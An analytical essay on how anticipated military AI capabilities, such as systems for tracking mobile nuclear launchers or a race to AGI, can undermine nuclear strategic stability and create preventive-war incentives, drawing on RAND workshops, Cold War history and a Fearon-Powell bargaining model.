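# How anticipated military AI can destabilise a rival before it is built

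## Why nuclear peace depends on confidence in retaliation

Nuclear-armed states avoid war with one another largely because each expects the other to retaliate. Strategists use the term strategic stability for a condition in which rivals have no strong incentive to attack, escalate or race for arms. New military technology can upset that stability before it exists, because a government that fears losing its ability to retaliate has reason to act before it does. An anticipated capability is a military capability that a rival thinks may come to exist, even if no one is building it or it could never work. Missile defence is the best-documented case, and artificial intelligence (AI) is the current one.

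Around 2000, Russia planned to protect its nuclear deterrent by relying on intercontinental missiles that move by road or rail, which are harder for an enemy to locate than missiles in fixed silos. It expected to scrap the large silo missiles left by the Soviet Union. Russian leaders then began to fear that the United States would learn to track the mobile launchers. According to Geist and Lohn's 2018 RAND Corporation report, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, this fear seems to have pushed Russia towards firing its missiles while an attack is still coming in, instead of absorbing the attack and retaliating afterwards. Russia also put money back into a large silo missile, the Sarmat, of a type it had once planned to give up. Yet Geist and Lohn judged that the techniques for tracking mobile launchers were still "forbiddingly difficult" in 2018.

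This interpretation is tentative, because outsiders can only infer Russian motives, and Moscow had other American programmes to worry about, including missile defences. But if it is right, Russia took on real risks in response to a capability that nobody had yet shown to work. Leaders who plan to fire during an attack have minutes to decide whether the attack is real, and in a crisis they may feel pressure to strike first.

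### What a second strike has to survive

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. It guards against a disarming first strike, an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. An attacker could attempt this without destroying every weapon, by hitting most of the launchers, cutting the links between leaders and crews, and hoping that missile defences stop some of the missiles that are still launched. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* quotes the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who compared retaliation to a course of six jumps, including bases, refuelling, communications and a workable route to the target, and warned that "A system must get over all six." A defender therefore has to worry about any new technology that could make its retaliation fail at one of them.

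A small improvement in a rival's ability to destroy missiles can greatly reduce the number left to retaliate. An imaginary state with 200 mobile missiles, facing a rival that can find and destroy 90 per cent of them, would have 20 left. If better sensors raised the rival's success rate to 95 per cent, the state would have ten left, half as many. A missile defence that would be hopeless against 200 missiles might also be able to stop ten. Because the state cannot observe the rival's true success rate, a cautious planner will assume it is high.

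When both rivals have a secure second strike, they live under mutual assured destruction (MAD): an all-out attack by either would bring retaliation that left both societies in ruins. Geist and Lohn describe MAD as a condition that both superpowers accepted grudgingly and hoped to escape. The reasoning that made it look tolerable owes much to Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, whose 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control* shaped American thinking on the subject. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of the later US-Soviet arms talks, sets out their argument. If striking first brings a great advantage and responding slowly brings a great loss, both sides keep their forces ready to launch at once. In a crisis, each may mistake the other's readiness for preparation to attack, and they could both start a war because each thinks the other is about to. Forces that can survive an attack reduce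 this danger, because each side then gains little by striking first and loses little by waiting. Schelling and Halperin wanted a balance "reasonably secure against shocks, alarms and perturbations".

The Soviet Union's ability to retaliate was never as secure as the theory required. In 1980, by American estimates, it kept 75 per cent of its strategic warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles and 20 per cent on submarines, while the United States kept 24 per cent on land-based missiles and 50 per cent at sea, where they were much harder to find. American missiles carrying several accurate warheads each had made fixed silos vulnerable. *Negotiating Primacy* reports that in 1979 the Soviet Union had strengthened its silos only enough for about 300 missiles to survive an American first strike, while American estimates ran as high as 650. Washington therefore thought Soviet forces were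 much safer than they were, and could easily misjudge how threatening its own programmes looked to Moscow. With more accurate American weapons on the way, Moscow pushed for a mobile missile, the Topol, which it began to deploy in 1985.

In July of that year the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to develop ways to attack mobile missiles. The aim was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force, according to a declassified history by the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* reports that the Americans listened for radio traffic between the launchers and their headquarters, mapped where the launchers went, and began developing a stealthy drone to watch them from above. The Cold War ended before the drone entered service. The article concludes that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable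 than most analysts believe. Its evidence is good for submarines, which the US Navy trailed for years. Its case on mobile missiles rests on hints, because much of the record is still secret, and it takes no position on whether an American strike would have succeeded. The programme still helps explain the later Russian fear of such a strike, since American planners had once set out to make one possible.

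Confidence in retaliation is a judgement, and governments with large arsenals have often lacked that confidence. The theory of the nuclear revolution, as Green summarises it in *The Revolution that Failed*, holds that once arsenals are big enough and safe enough from attack, no state can hope to gain by launching a nuclear war. The United States had a better-hidden arsenal than the Soviet Union, yet a *Book Review Roundtable* on Green's history notes that most American decision-makers of the 1970s thought the balance "delicate" and worried a great deal about whether their own forces would survive.

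Confidence in retaliation encourages restraint. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) points out that Britain and France have long kept forces just large enough to get through Moscow's missile defences, and have not tried to match Russia's arsenal. China also relied for decades on a small force and a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but it is now expanding that force. *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023) examines Chinese-language debates on the subject and finds an emerging spiral between China and the United States, in which steps one side takes for its own safety alarm the other because conventional and nuclear forces are tied together. A Chinese analyst cited by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, wrote in 2019 that the growing American ability to detect, track and attack missiles threatens China's nuclear forces and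 weakens mutual vulnerability.

### Three kinds of stability

Geist and Lohn divide strategic stability by time scale. First-strike stability concerns an attack without warning, and it holds when no state can launch one without seriously fearing a devastating reply. Crisis stability concerns the days and hours of a confrontation, such as those over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s, when leaders try not to look weak and move nuclear forces to send signals. It holds when they can do this without the confrontation escalating into war. Arms-race stability concerns a period of years, and it holds when neither side has a military advantage it could exploit, so neither has to build weapons quickly.

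*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) defines strategic stability more narrowly, as mutual deterrence with no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. Some disputes over whether a technology is "destabilising" arise because people are using different definitions of stability.

A measure that strengthens one kind of stability can weaken another. Late in the Cold War, Soviet leaders feared a strike that would kill them before they could order retaliation. They reportedly considered a system, nicknamed Dead Hand, that would automatically launch the surviving missiles if it lost contact with the leadership. Such a system is close to ideal for first-strike stability, because killing the leaders would not save the attacker from retaliation. But Geist and Lohn call large automatic retaliation in a crisis "a recipe for disaster". Accidents and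 misreadings are more likely then, and no one could persuade the system to call off a mistaken launch. Moscow apparently settled on a version called Perimetr, which passes launch authority to field commanders and keeps a human in the decision.

Firing during an attack is a milder form of the same trade-off. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system malfunctioned and falsely reported an American attack. Leaders have time to discover such an error if their forces can survive an attack, but may not if they must fire within minutes. China is now taking on some of this risk. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense assessed that China uses large radars and infrared satellites to detect incoming missiles, so that it can fire back before the first warheads explode. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* warns that this creates more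 opportunities for a nuclear exchange to start from a false signal or technical fault. The American military tries to limit the same danger by requiring two different sources of information before it trusts a warning.

Trinkunas and Lin list other things a state might do if it doubted its forces: lower the threshold for nuclear use, authorise field commanders in advance to launch, or plan to hit the rival's nuclear forces first. Each would make retaliation, or at least nuclear use, more certain and a crisis more dangerous.

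Some measures avoid this trade-off. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that the United States could give up its fixed land-based missiles, rely on submarines and bombers, and wait until warheads had verifiably landed before retaliating. An enemy would then gain little by striking first, and a false alarm would do less harm. But the plan depends on concealment, so advances in sensing could undermine it. *The Standstill Conundrum* warns that sensors everywhere, combined with large-scale data analysis, may let an adversary reliably detect even submarines and mobile missiles. Geist and Lohn stress that such a system can do damage if a rival merely believes in it.

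### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A state that doubts its future ability to retaliate might decide to attack, either pre-emptively or preventively. A pre-emptive attacker believes its rival is about to attack. In June 1967 Israel struck Egypt's air force on the ground while Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai. Historians still argue over what Egypt would have done, but the attack counts as pre-emptive because Israel believed war was imminent. A preventive attacker acts now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. The standard example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981. Iraq had no bomb, but Israel acted because the reactor might help it build one.

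International law generally accepts a truly pre-emptive attack as self-defence, but usually not a preventive one. The two also require different intelligence. A government considering pre-emption needs to know what its rival intends this week, which a spy or an intercepted message might reveal. Prevention requires knowing what the rival will be able to do, and want to do, years from now, and perhaps nobody, including the rival, knows that.

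Discussion of AI often uses "pre-emption" for both pre-emption and prevention. The United States' National Security Strategy of 2002 had already applied the word to threats that were still taking shape. Geist and Lohn report the argument that a state facing the potential loss of its second strike would be under pressure to launch a "preemptive first strike", although a loss that still lies ahead gives a preventive motive. Trinkunas and Lin write of "incentives for preemption" mostly with crises in mind, where the word fits better. Writing on AI competition sometimes uses the more exact term. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examines a proposal under which rivals would answer any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage.

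A weapon that has not been built poses no imminent threat of attack, so the motive for striking first is mainly preventive. Waiting may make things worse, and a rival that will be stronger later cannot easily bind itself now not to exploit its strength. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Because the threat develops over months or years, there is time for responses short of war, such as building more missiles, hiding them better or negotiating limits.

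A state that suspects its rival has secretly fielded a system able to track all its launchers has an added, pre-emptive motive to strike. In a crisis, it has to reckon that a disarming strike could come that day and destroy any missiles it has held back. Strategists call this "use it or lose it". Outsiders may not know when a programme has gone from a plan to a working tool, especially if the last step is better software running on satellites already in orbit. A government that has long worried about a rival's future capability could therefore enter a crisis unable to rule out that the rival already has it.

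### Terms for advanced AI

Some of the present fear concerns the general advance of AI more than any single weapon. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of them. Some writers suggest that if only one state had such AI, it would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all other actors.

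Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define that advantage more strictly, requiring that the leading state also be able to sustain its position indefinitely. This standard is hard to meet against a nuclear power, because the leader would have to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a level it could accept. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that AI will make this possible, but they also think the prospect alone might tempt a foreign government into preventive conflict. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of such a war to be low in absolute terms.

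## How an unbuilt weapon enters a rival's planning

A weapon can influence a rival's plans while it is still an idea, because the people who want it have to argue for it, often in public. Foreign analysts read their research, funding requests and speeches. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon wrote that work on chess-playing computers could soon lead to "machines for making strategic decisions in simplified military operations". Geist and Lohn cite the article as an example of how early AI researchers won government support by promising military uses. In the late 1980s American researchers worked on the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, which aimed to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing the Soviet Union's mobile missile launchers. The AI of the time could not do this, but a Soviet analyst who knew of the project would have had good reason to worry about where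 it might lead.

Officials have since made much larger claims about AI. General James Rainey, who ran the US Army's modernisation command, called the present change "as significant as the nuclear arms race" (Lin, *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, 2026). David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, said in 2025 that AI could "alter the balance of power in the world". In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

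Demonstrations can send a stronger signal, although the audience may misread it. In November 2015 Russian television cameras lingered on a supposedly secret briefing slide showing Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to carry an enormous nuclear warhead to the American coast. Most Western observers concluded that Russia had leaked the slide on purpose. Western observers saw the drone as a doomsday weapon, but Geist and Lohn think Moscow probably intended it as a last resort for retaliation after a first strike, when it could find its own way past American defences.

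### Estimating without anything to count

A rival that notices a signal then has to judge how far the programme has got. This was easier with nuclear weapons. After the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe that their monopoly had ended until they saw further intelligence, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. The Institute expects no equivalent of the paper filter for superintelligence. It cites the surprise at the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap and capable models as a sign of how easily governments misjudge a competitor's progress.

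Unlike planes and missiles, AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it. Tests of an AI system's abilities are also imprecise, so two governments looking at the same system may reach different conclusions about the balance of power.

A government also cannot easily prove that it is not building the weapon its rival fears. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Nuclear plants are separate, specialised sites, so an inspector can visit one without learning much about the host's tanks or aircraft. Military and civilian AI, however, often run on the same models. To check what a model is for, an inspector might need its algorithms and training data, which would reveal commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe expect breakthroughs towards AGI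 to be fairly visible, because the private companies making them want publicity. But they add that a state could use this open commercial work to hide military work, and that its rivals will suspect it of doing so.

Some of the physical equipment is easier to monitor than the software. A system for finding mobile missiles needs satellites, drones or other sensors, and experts at one of the RAND workshops described below thought that states could monitor and limit these sensors. A rival might therefore know roughly how many satellites are overhead but have little idea what the software can do with their images.

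### Why planners lean towards the worst case

Planners have to design nuclear forces before they know what a rival's AI will be able to do, because these forces take decades to design and build and then stay in service for decades more. A submarine ordered now will have to hide from the sensors and software of the 2050s. Geist and Lohn report that one workshop assumed that the weapons of 2040 would look much like those already in development, because military procurement is slow, but that AI could progress much faster. Planners therefore have to rely on forecasts of a rival's AI that they know may be badly wrong.

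The two ways of being wrong have very unequal costs. If a state prepares for a weapon that never arrives, it wastes money. If it fails to prepare for one that does arrive, it may lose its ability to retaliate. Preparing for an uncertain danger is a hedge, and on average it pays when

(probability of the capability) × (loss if unprepared) > cost of the hedge.

Suppose a planner gives a rival a 5 per cent chance of developing a system that can find all the state's missile launchers, and that being unprepared for it would mean a loss of 100 units. The expected loss is 5 units, so it is worth giving up 3 units for a hedge that fully protects the launchers. The planner would be right to prepare even though there is a 95 per cent chance that the system will never appear and the hedge will prove unnecessary.

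The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If the hedge would protect the launchers only half the time, it saves 2.5 units on average, less than the 3 it requires. The potential loss also includes national destruction, which is so large that almost any hedge looks justified, however unlikely the threat. But no state can hedge against every such threat, since twenty hedges at 3 units each would total 60 units. Planners have to choose which unlikely weapons to take seriously, and publicity may well influence the choice.

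Some hedges cost little money but make war more likely. A policy of launching missiles during an attack is far cheaper than building new submarines. But suppose it costs 1 unit and raises the chance of an accidental nuclear war, with the same loss of 100, by 5 percentage points. The spending and added expected loss then total 6 units, more than the 5 the policy could save. A planner who counts only the money would wrongly adopt it. Trinkunas and Lin argue that states have an incentive to adopt riskier nuclear postures because nobody yet knows what new technologies will do once armed forces field them.

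The rival is making the same calculation. Suppose both sides initially see a 5 per cent chance of losing their forces, and each spends 3 units on extra missiles. Each intends the missiles for retaliation, but they could also be used to attack, and neither side can tell which use the other intends. Both therefore raise their estimate to 8 per cent, which raises the expected loss to 8 units and makes a second hedge costing 6 units worthwhile. Each side has now spent 9 units because of an expected loss that began at 5. Every purchase made sense given the estimates at the time, yet neither side has built the tracking system that both originally feared. Political scientists call this spiral a security dilemma.

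Something similar happened with missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. According to Lin, the United States deployed them in the early 1970s to counter the growing Soviet missile force and Soviet missile defences. American officials assumed that nobody would match their miniaturisation for a generation. The Soviet Union soon did, and its larger missiles could carry more warheads each. A missile with ten warheads can destroy five silos if two warheads are aimed at each. Both sides were worse off, because each could now hope to destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own if it fired first. Lin calls the original mistake the "fallacy of the last move", the physicist Herbert York's term for the belief that one new weapon will settle a competition for good. Because these weapons existed and worked, the case is better evidence of what happens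 when a rival matches a weapon built as a hedge than of what an imaginary weapon can do.

### The RAND workshops of 2017

Geist and Lohn drew on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017 to consider how AI might affect nuclear security by 2040. The 16 participants in Santa Monica began with four imagined futures. In one, Russia was well ahead in nuclear arms, and in another, Pakistan had stopped an Indian invasion with tactical nuclear weapons. The participants then worked out what forces each country would have and which uses of AI might interest it. They seemed to agree that advanced AI would probably make a standoff less stable, although they supposed that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counter.

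In San Francisco, 19 people split into groups to discuss whether AI could track and target a rival's retaliatory forces. A group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these networks, one AI program learns to produce fakes that another cannot tell from real examples. The group thought most machine learning could be fooled in a similar way, so states could hide their launchers from it. In Arlington, Virginia, the 15 participants included officials from the US Army, the Pentagon and the State Department. When asked how they would protect American forces from such a system, they suggested targeting its sensors and communications rather than the AI itself.

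Geist and Lohn sort the opinions they heard into three camps. "Complacents" thought that AI would change little. They expected that even in 2040 data would be too scarce and decoys too hard to tell from real launchers. They also argued that a machine could judge the evidence for nuclear escalation better than people only if it also surpassed them at general reasoning. That argument was more reassuring in 2017, when such a machine seemed remote, than it is now. Rendall and colleagues note that forecasts of AGI's arrival have quickly moved closer, and that many people now expect it within a decade.

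"Alarmists" feared that AI would expose forces that are now safe, and some would not trust an algorithm with any part of a nuclear decision. They also argued that a tracking system could do harm without working well, because a frightened rival might attack or build more weapons. "Subversionists" concentrated on how easily an opponent can trick AI. A state confident that it can fool a rival's tracking system has less to fear from it, but one that believes it can fool a rival's early-warning system might be tempted to strike.

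The views of roughly fifty people at meetings run by an American research organisation cannot show what planners in Moscow or Beijing think. Geist and Lohn also suspect that the engineers who came were more interested in AI safety than most of their colleagues, so the Complacent view may have been more common in the field than at the meetings. Still, if specialists talking freely could not agree on whether such a system would work, a rival government with no access to the programme can hardly be certain that it would fail.

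Geist and Lohn conclude that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". This conclusion can hold even if the Complacents are right about every technical obstacle, because the danger comes from what the rival believes. The belief does need some support, since a tracking system that everyone thought absurd would frighten nobody. Geist and Lohn themselves worry about AI that falls somewhere between useless and fully effective.

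### Is a nearly effective weapon more dangerous than a working one?

Geist and Lohn also suggest that a nearly effective capability "might be even more dangerous than one that already works". This is plausible because a state that knows its rival can disarm it may back down in a crisis, while one that fears being disarmed soon still has its missiles and a reason to act against the danger while it can. The workshop participants agreed that the riskiest time would be just after AI made a new capability possible, when mistakes and misunderstandings are most likely. Given enough peacetime, the system would become more reliable or people would learn its limits.

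An attacker who understands the odds, however, has good reason to hold back. Suppose a rival has a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each of the imaginary state's 200 mobile missiles. If the chances are independent, the rival has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying all 200, and on average two will survive. Two nuclear-armed missiles may be enough to deter an attack. An attacker who does not even know its own success rate has still more reason to hold back. The Modern War Institute similarly thinks that uncertainty over the nuclear balance could reduce the incentive to strike first, though it could also encourage arms racing and aggressive spying.

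If both sides judged a nearly effective system accurately, it would be safer than one that works, because both would know it might fail. Geist and Lohn's claim seems right only where someone overrates the system, which may lead a defender to act out of fear or an owner to attack. Either side could easily make this mistake, because neither can test the software against a real enemy's hidden forces. But the claim remains a conjecture, and the danger may lead more to years of arms racing than to a sudden attack.

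### Belief, progress and hype

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, applies the same reasoning to AGI in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that the AI race could cause a war only if it gave leaders a motive to use force and they then decided that force was worth the risks. Mueller concludes that deterrence depends less on the actual rate of progress towards AGI, and the actual consequences of reaching it first, than on what leaders believe and expect about them. If Chinese leaders were convinced that an American company was a year from AGI and that AGI would mean American domination, they would have to decide this year how to respond, even if AGI were really twenty years away.

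This argument is based on how deterrence works, not on a study of what particular leaders believe, and it may understate how much technical progress changes those beliefs over time. Governments revise their views when a rival releases something impressive, as the reaction to DeepSeek showed. But their beliefs can differ from the state of the technology for a long time, which gives people who want to exaggerate ample opportunity.

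In a podcast for the Texas National Security Review's *New Tech, Old Traps* (2026), Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, explained that new technology is easy to oversell because nobody has it yet, so "you can paint a picture of it that glosses over difficulties". His essay for the same journal gives many examples. A US Navy research official called the electromagnetic rail gun, which fires projectiles with magnetic force, a "revolutionary leap". The Navy cancelled it in 2021 after fifteen years and about $500 million. Its barrels wore out quickly, and ships could not supply enough power. Sheila Widnall, a former Air Force secretary, thought a laser carried on a converted Boeing 747 might rank with the atomic bomb. The Pentagon shelved the laser in 2011. The aircraft would have had to circle slowly inside enemy airspace, waiting for missiles to launch.

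Lin attributes much of this to competition for money. A programme manager who is candid about problems may lose the budget to someone else, so managers tend to report good news. Some exaggerate deliberately and others persuade themselves. Outsiders cannot tell which, and Lin writes that they are "forced to take the proffered statements at face value". Lin is concerned with how this misleads Americans who buy weapons, but it seems fair to infer that it also frightens rivals. An official in Moscow or Beijing knows less about an American programme than Congress does, and has more to lose by wrongly dismissing it. Defence officials there may also want a larger budget, and Rendall and colleagues point to past cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

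The rival cannot solve the problem by ignoring hype. Lin cites Amara's Law, a rule of thumb that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. In 1977 American government auditors criticised the plan for GPS because the armed forces had not shown that they needed it. Almost every American military vehicle and weapon now relies on GPS.

Military AI has a similarly mixed record in Lin's account. It has made American missile-warning satellites considerably more sensitive. But one experimental program for spotting missiles was right only about 25 per cent of the time when the images came from a new angle, and it reported 90 per cent confidence in its wrong answers. A squad of marines got past another system by hiding under cardboard boxes and turning somersaults. Such failures are weak evidence of what later systems can do, and a foreign planner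 would be unwise to count on them recurring.

Both Mueller and the Modern War Institute advise American officials to speak with more restraint about AI as a decisive weapon. Mueller doubts that this would help much, because the government has a small voice compared with AI companies. The companies have a strong incentive to promise a revolution, since doing so attracts investors.

### Might leaders simply not believe it?

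All of this assumes that leaders take the threat seriously, and Rendall and colleagues think many may not. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and politicians with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. That would make preventive war less likely, since few leaders would risk a nuclear exchange over something they did not believe in. Rendall and colleagues do not find this very comforting, because the same complacency could lead governments to neglect the danger of losing control of AI.

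Disbelief in superintelligence also offers only partial protection. A general who thinks superintelligence is fantasy can still worry about a program that finds missile launchers in satellite images. And disbelief may not last. Rendall and colleagues think preventive action would become much more likely if a state could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

The available evidence suggests that China is more concerned about American surveillance and missiles than about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as though it were racing the United States to superintelligence. They see little of the secrecy and control over technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by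 US-associated actors". A secret programme would leave few public traces, so China's public behaviour is weak evidence of what its leaders privately intend. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 news report that China was beginning to talk about superintelligence, and they warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. President Trump presented AI as a contest in September 2026, saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

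Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might also see advantages in letting the United States build AGI first. They could plan to copy American breakthroughs and put them to use faster, in which case attacking American laboratories would be self-defeating. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Mueller raises these as possibilities and does not present them as established Chinese policy.

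There is better evidence of Chinese concern about narrower military uses. Geist and Lohn wrote in 2018 that both China and Russia appeared to believe the United States was trying to use AI to threaten their nuclear forces. Reassurance is difficult, they wrote, partly because the United States wants to track the mobile missiles of a minor nuclear power, and Russia and China fear that the same technology would eventually work against theirs. The Chinese-language debates of 2019 and 2023 described earlier are consistent with this concern, as is China's recent move towards firing before an enemy's warheads land. According to the Modern War Institute, Chinese analysts have also discussed using large groups of underwater drones to follow American missile submarines, so at least some of them think autonomous systems could threaten submarines.

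Chinese officials have been more cautious about AI inside their own nuclear forces. Trinkunas and Lin report that China and the United States agreed in 2024 to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. But promises to keep humans in charge often don't make clear whether they also cover the software that interprets early-warning data, a problem the Modern War Institute credits Lin with pointing out.

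Russian beliefs are harder to establish. In 2018, Geist and Lohn described a heated debate in the Russian military press about how vulnerable the country's forces were, among analysts who tended to assume the worst about American capabilities. The Modern War Institute infers more recent thinking largely from the systems Russia has kept or is building. Russia reportedly still has the Soviet-era Perimetr system. It is also developing the drone from the 2015 broadcast, now called Poseidon, and is the only state so far to have said it is willing to deploy a fully autonomous nuclear-armed weapon. The Institute sees Poseidon as a sign partly of lasting Russian fears about the credibility of its deterrent and partly of a growing appetite for nuclear threats. But the drone would also make sense for a government that worried mainly about American missile defences and gave little thought to American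 AI.

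## Why an expected loss of power can make attacking now look better than waiting

A government that fears a rival's future capability can bargain before considering an attack. War destroys things both sides value, so there should be some settlement that each prefers to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why states that weigh the costs of war still fail to reach a settlement. Leaders may hide or exaggerate their strength, so neither side knows what the other would accept. Alternatively, both sides may know of a deal they prefer to war but be unable to trust each other to keep it.

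Fearon traces preventive war to a commitment problem. A rising state does not want to be attacked while it is weak, so it has good reason to promise moderation, but no higher authority can hold it to that promise once it is strong. The declining state can foresee this. It may attack now because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects the rival to attack. This can happen when both sides agree about who is stronger and fully understand each other's motives.

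German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power. Even without attacking Germany, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and threatened the stability of Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there, but Fearon thinks nobody would have bothered to propose such a deal because it was so plainly unenforceable. He does not claim that this reasoning alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and their fear of its growth made them more willing to take the chance that it would not.

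### A model of the choice

A small model, adapted from Fearon and from Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), shows how large the expected loss must be for attacking now to look better than waiting. In every period, two states divide a good, such as territory or influence, worth 1. If the declining state fights now, it wins the whole good for ever with probability p1. If it waits, its chance of winning a later war falls to p2. War reduces its payoff by c in every period. It values a payoff next period at δ times the same payoff today, with δ between 0 and 1, so a payoff of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total.

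By attacking now, the declining state expects p1 − c per period, or (p1 − c)/(1 − δ) in all. To dissuade it, the rising state can hand over at most the whole good this period, worth 1. From the next period on, the rising state need offer only enough to stop a weaker opponent from fighting, which is p2 − c. Attacking is therefore better when

(p1 − c)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ(p2 − c)/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives

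p1 − p2 > (1 − δ)(1 − p1 + c)/δ.

Attacking now is worthwhile for a state when the loss of power it expects is larger than a certain threshold. That threshold is higher when war is costly and lower when the state cares a lot about the future.

An anticipated capability may never arrive. Let q be the probability that the declining state gives to its arrival, and suppose that the odds stay at p1 if it does not arrive. The expected shift is then q(p1 − p2), and the condition becomes

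q(p1 − p2) > (1 − δ)(1 − p1 + c)/δ.

This version holds if p2 is at least c. If p2 is lower, the declining state would rather concede everything than fight later, so its later payoff is zero and cannot fall further.

If p1 = 0.6, p2 = 0.2, c = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the right side is 0.1 × 0.5/0.9, or about 0.056. The possible shift is 0.4, so the state attacks if q is above about 14 per cent. War is worth 0.5 per period to it. If it accepts the whole good this period instead, it gains an extra 0.5 once. But if the capability arrives, it loses 0.4 in every later period, which adds up to 3.6 at today's value. A 14 per cent chance of losing 3.6 cancels the gain of 0.5, so just above that probability the state would attack even though it thought the weapon would probably never appear.

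The motive to attack depends only on the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. A 14 per cent chance of losing 0.4 is as strong a motive as a 28 per cent chance of losing 0.2, or a certain loss of 0.056. A powerful weapon that is merely plausible can therefore frighten a rival more than a modest improvement that is sure to come, and exaggerating a weapon's power can be as dangerous as exaggerating its likelihood. But in this example the state can lose at most 0.5 per period, no matter how powerful the weapon is, so war is never justified if the state believes the chance of the loss is below about 11 per cent.

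The result also depends heavily on which side keeps the gains from peace. The example assumes that the rising state later keeps everything the two sides gain by not fighting. Powell considers the most generous promise a declining state could believe, in which the rising state keeps only what it could have won by force. If war would also reduce the rising state's payoff by 0.1 per period, the declining state would later get p2 + 0.1 instead of p2 − 0.1. It would then have to be about 64 per cent sure of the shift before attacking. Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts more from one period to the next than the two sides would gain by avoiding war. A shift spread over many periods is less likely to meet this condition.

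Powell finds the same mechanism in pre-emptive war. A state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first, so if striking first greatly improves the odds of winning, agreeing to talk shifts power to the rival. If the states are very patient and war would destroy a fifth of what they are disputing, no peaceful division is safe once striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. The "use it or lose it" pressure in a nuclear crisis is an example of this mechanism.

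### When war costs too much

Raising the cost of war weakens the motive to attack and eventually removes it. In the example, even a shift that is certain to happen no longer justifies war once c reaches 0.5, because fighting is then worth 1 in total, the same as holding the whole good for one period. If c exceeds p1, fighting is worse than conceding everything immediately. A nuclear war would easily pass this point, since its costs could exceed the value of anything the two sides were dividing.

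Between nuclear powers, a new capability may matter less for the odds of winning than for how much damage the rival would suffer in a war. A rival that could destroy all of a state's missiles could attack that state without suffering retaliation. The threatened state would have a great deal to lose, but starting a nuclear war today would not save it as long as the rival's missiles work. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

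They also point out that the United States was willing to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that leaders facing such a choice weigh a risk of catastrophe, which may be small. Suppose nuclear war counts as a loss of 100, ten times the value of the good in the example. If the power shift were certain, attacking would gain the declining state 3.1, which would justify at most a 3 per cent risk of nuclear war. But suppose its leaders think that living under a dominant rival would be half as bad as nuclear war, and that there is a 20 per cent chance of this happening. They might then accept a risk of nearly 10 per cent to prevent it. The risk they would accept therefore depends heavily on how bad they think domination would be, which cannot be determined from the model.

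### Attacks that fail and sabotage that might not

The calculation so far assumes that war settles the matter for good, but in practice an attack on an AI programme might miss something important. States could try cyberattacks or strike data centres, though Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks would work. If an attack has only an even chance of stopping the programme, the level of belief needed to justify it doubles, from 14 to 28 per cent.

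In the example, an attack that only postpones the shift by three periods saves about 27 per cent of what a permanent success would save, so the state would have to be about 51 per cent sure of the danger to attack. A delay of one period would not justify war even if the shift were certain. Delay is probably a more realistic hope than permanent success, because surviving researchers can rebuild and copies of a model may exist elsewhere.

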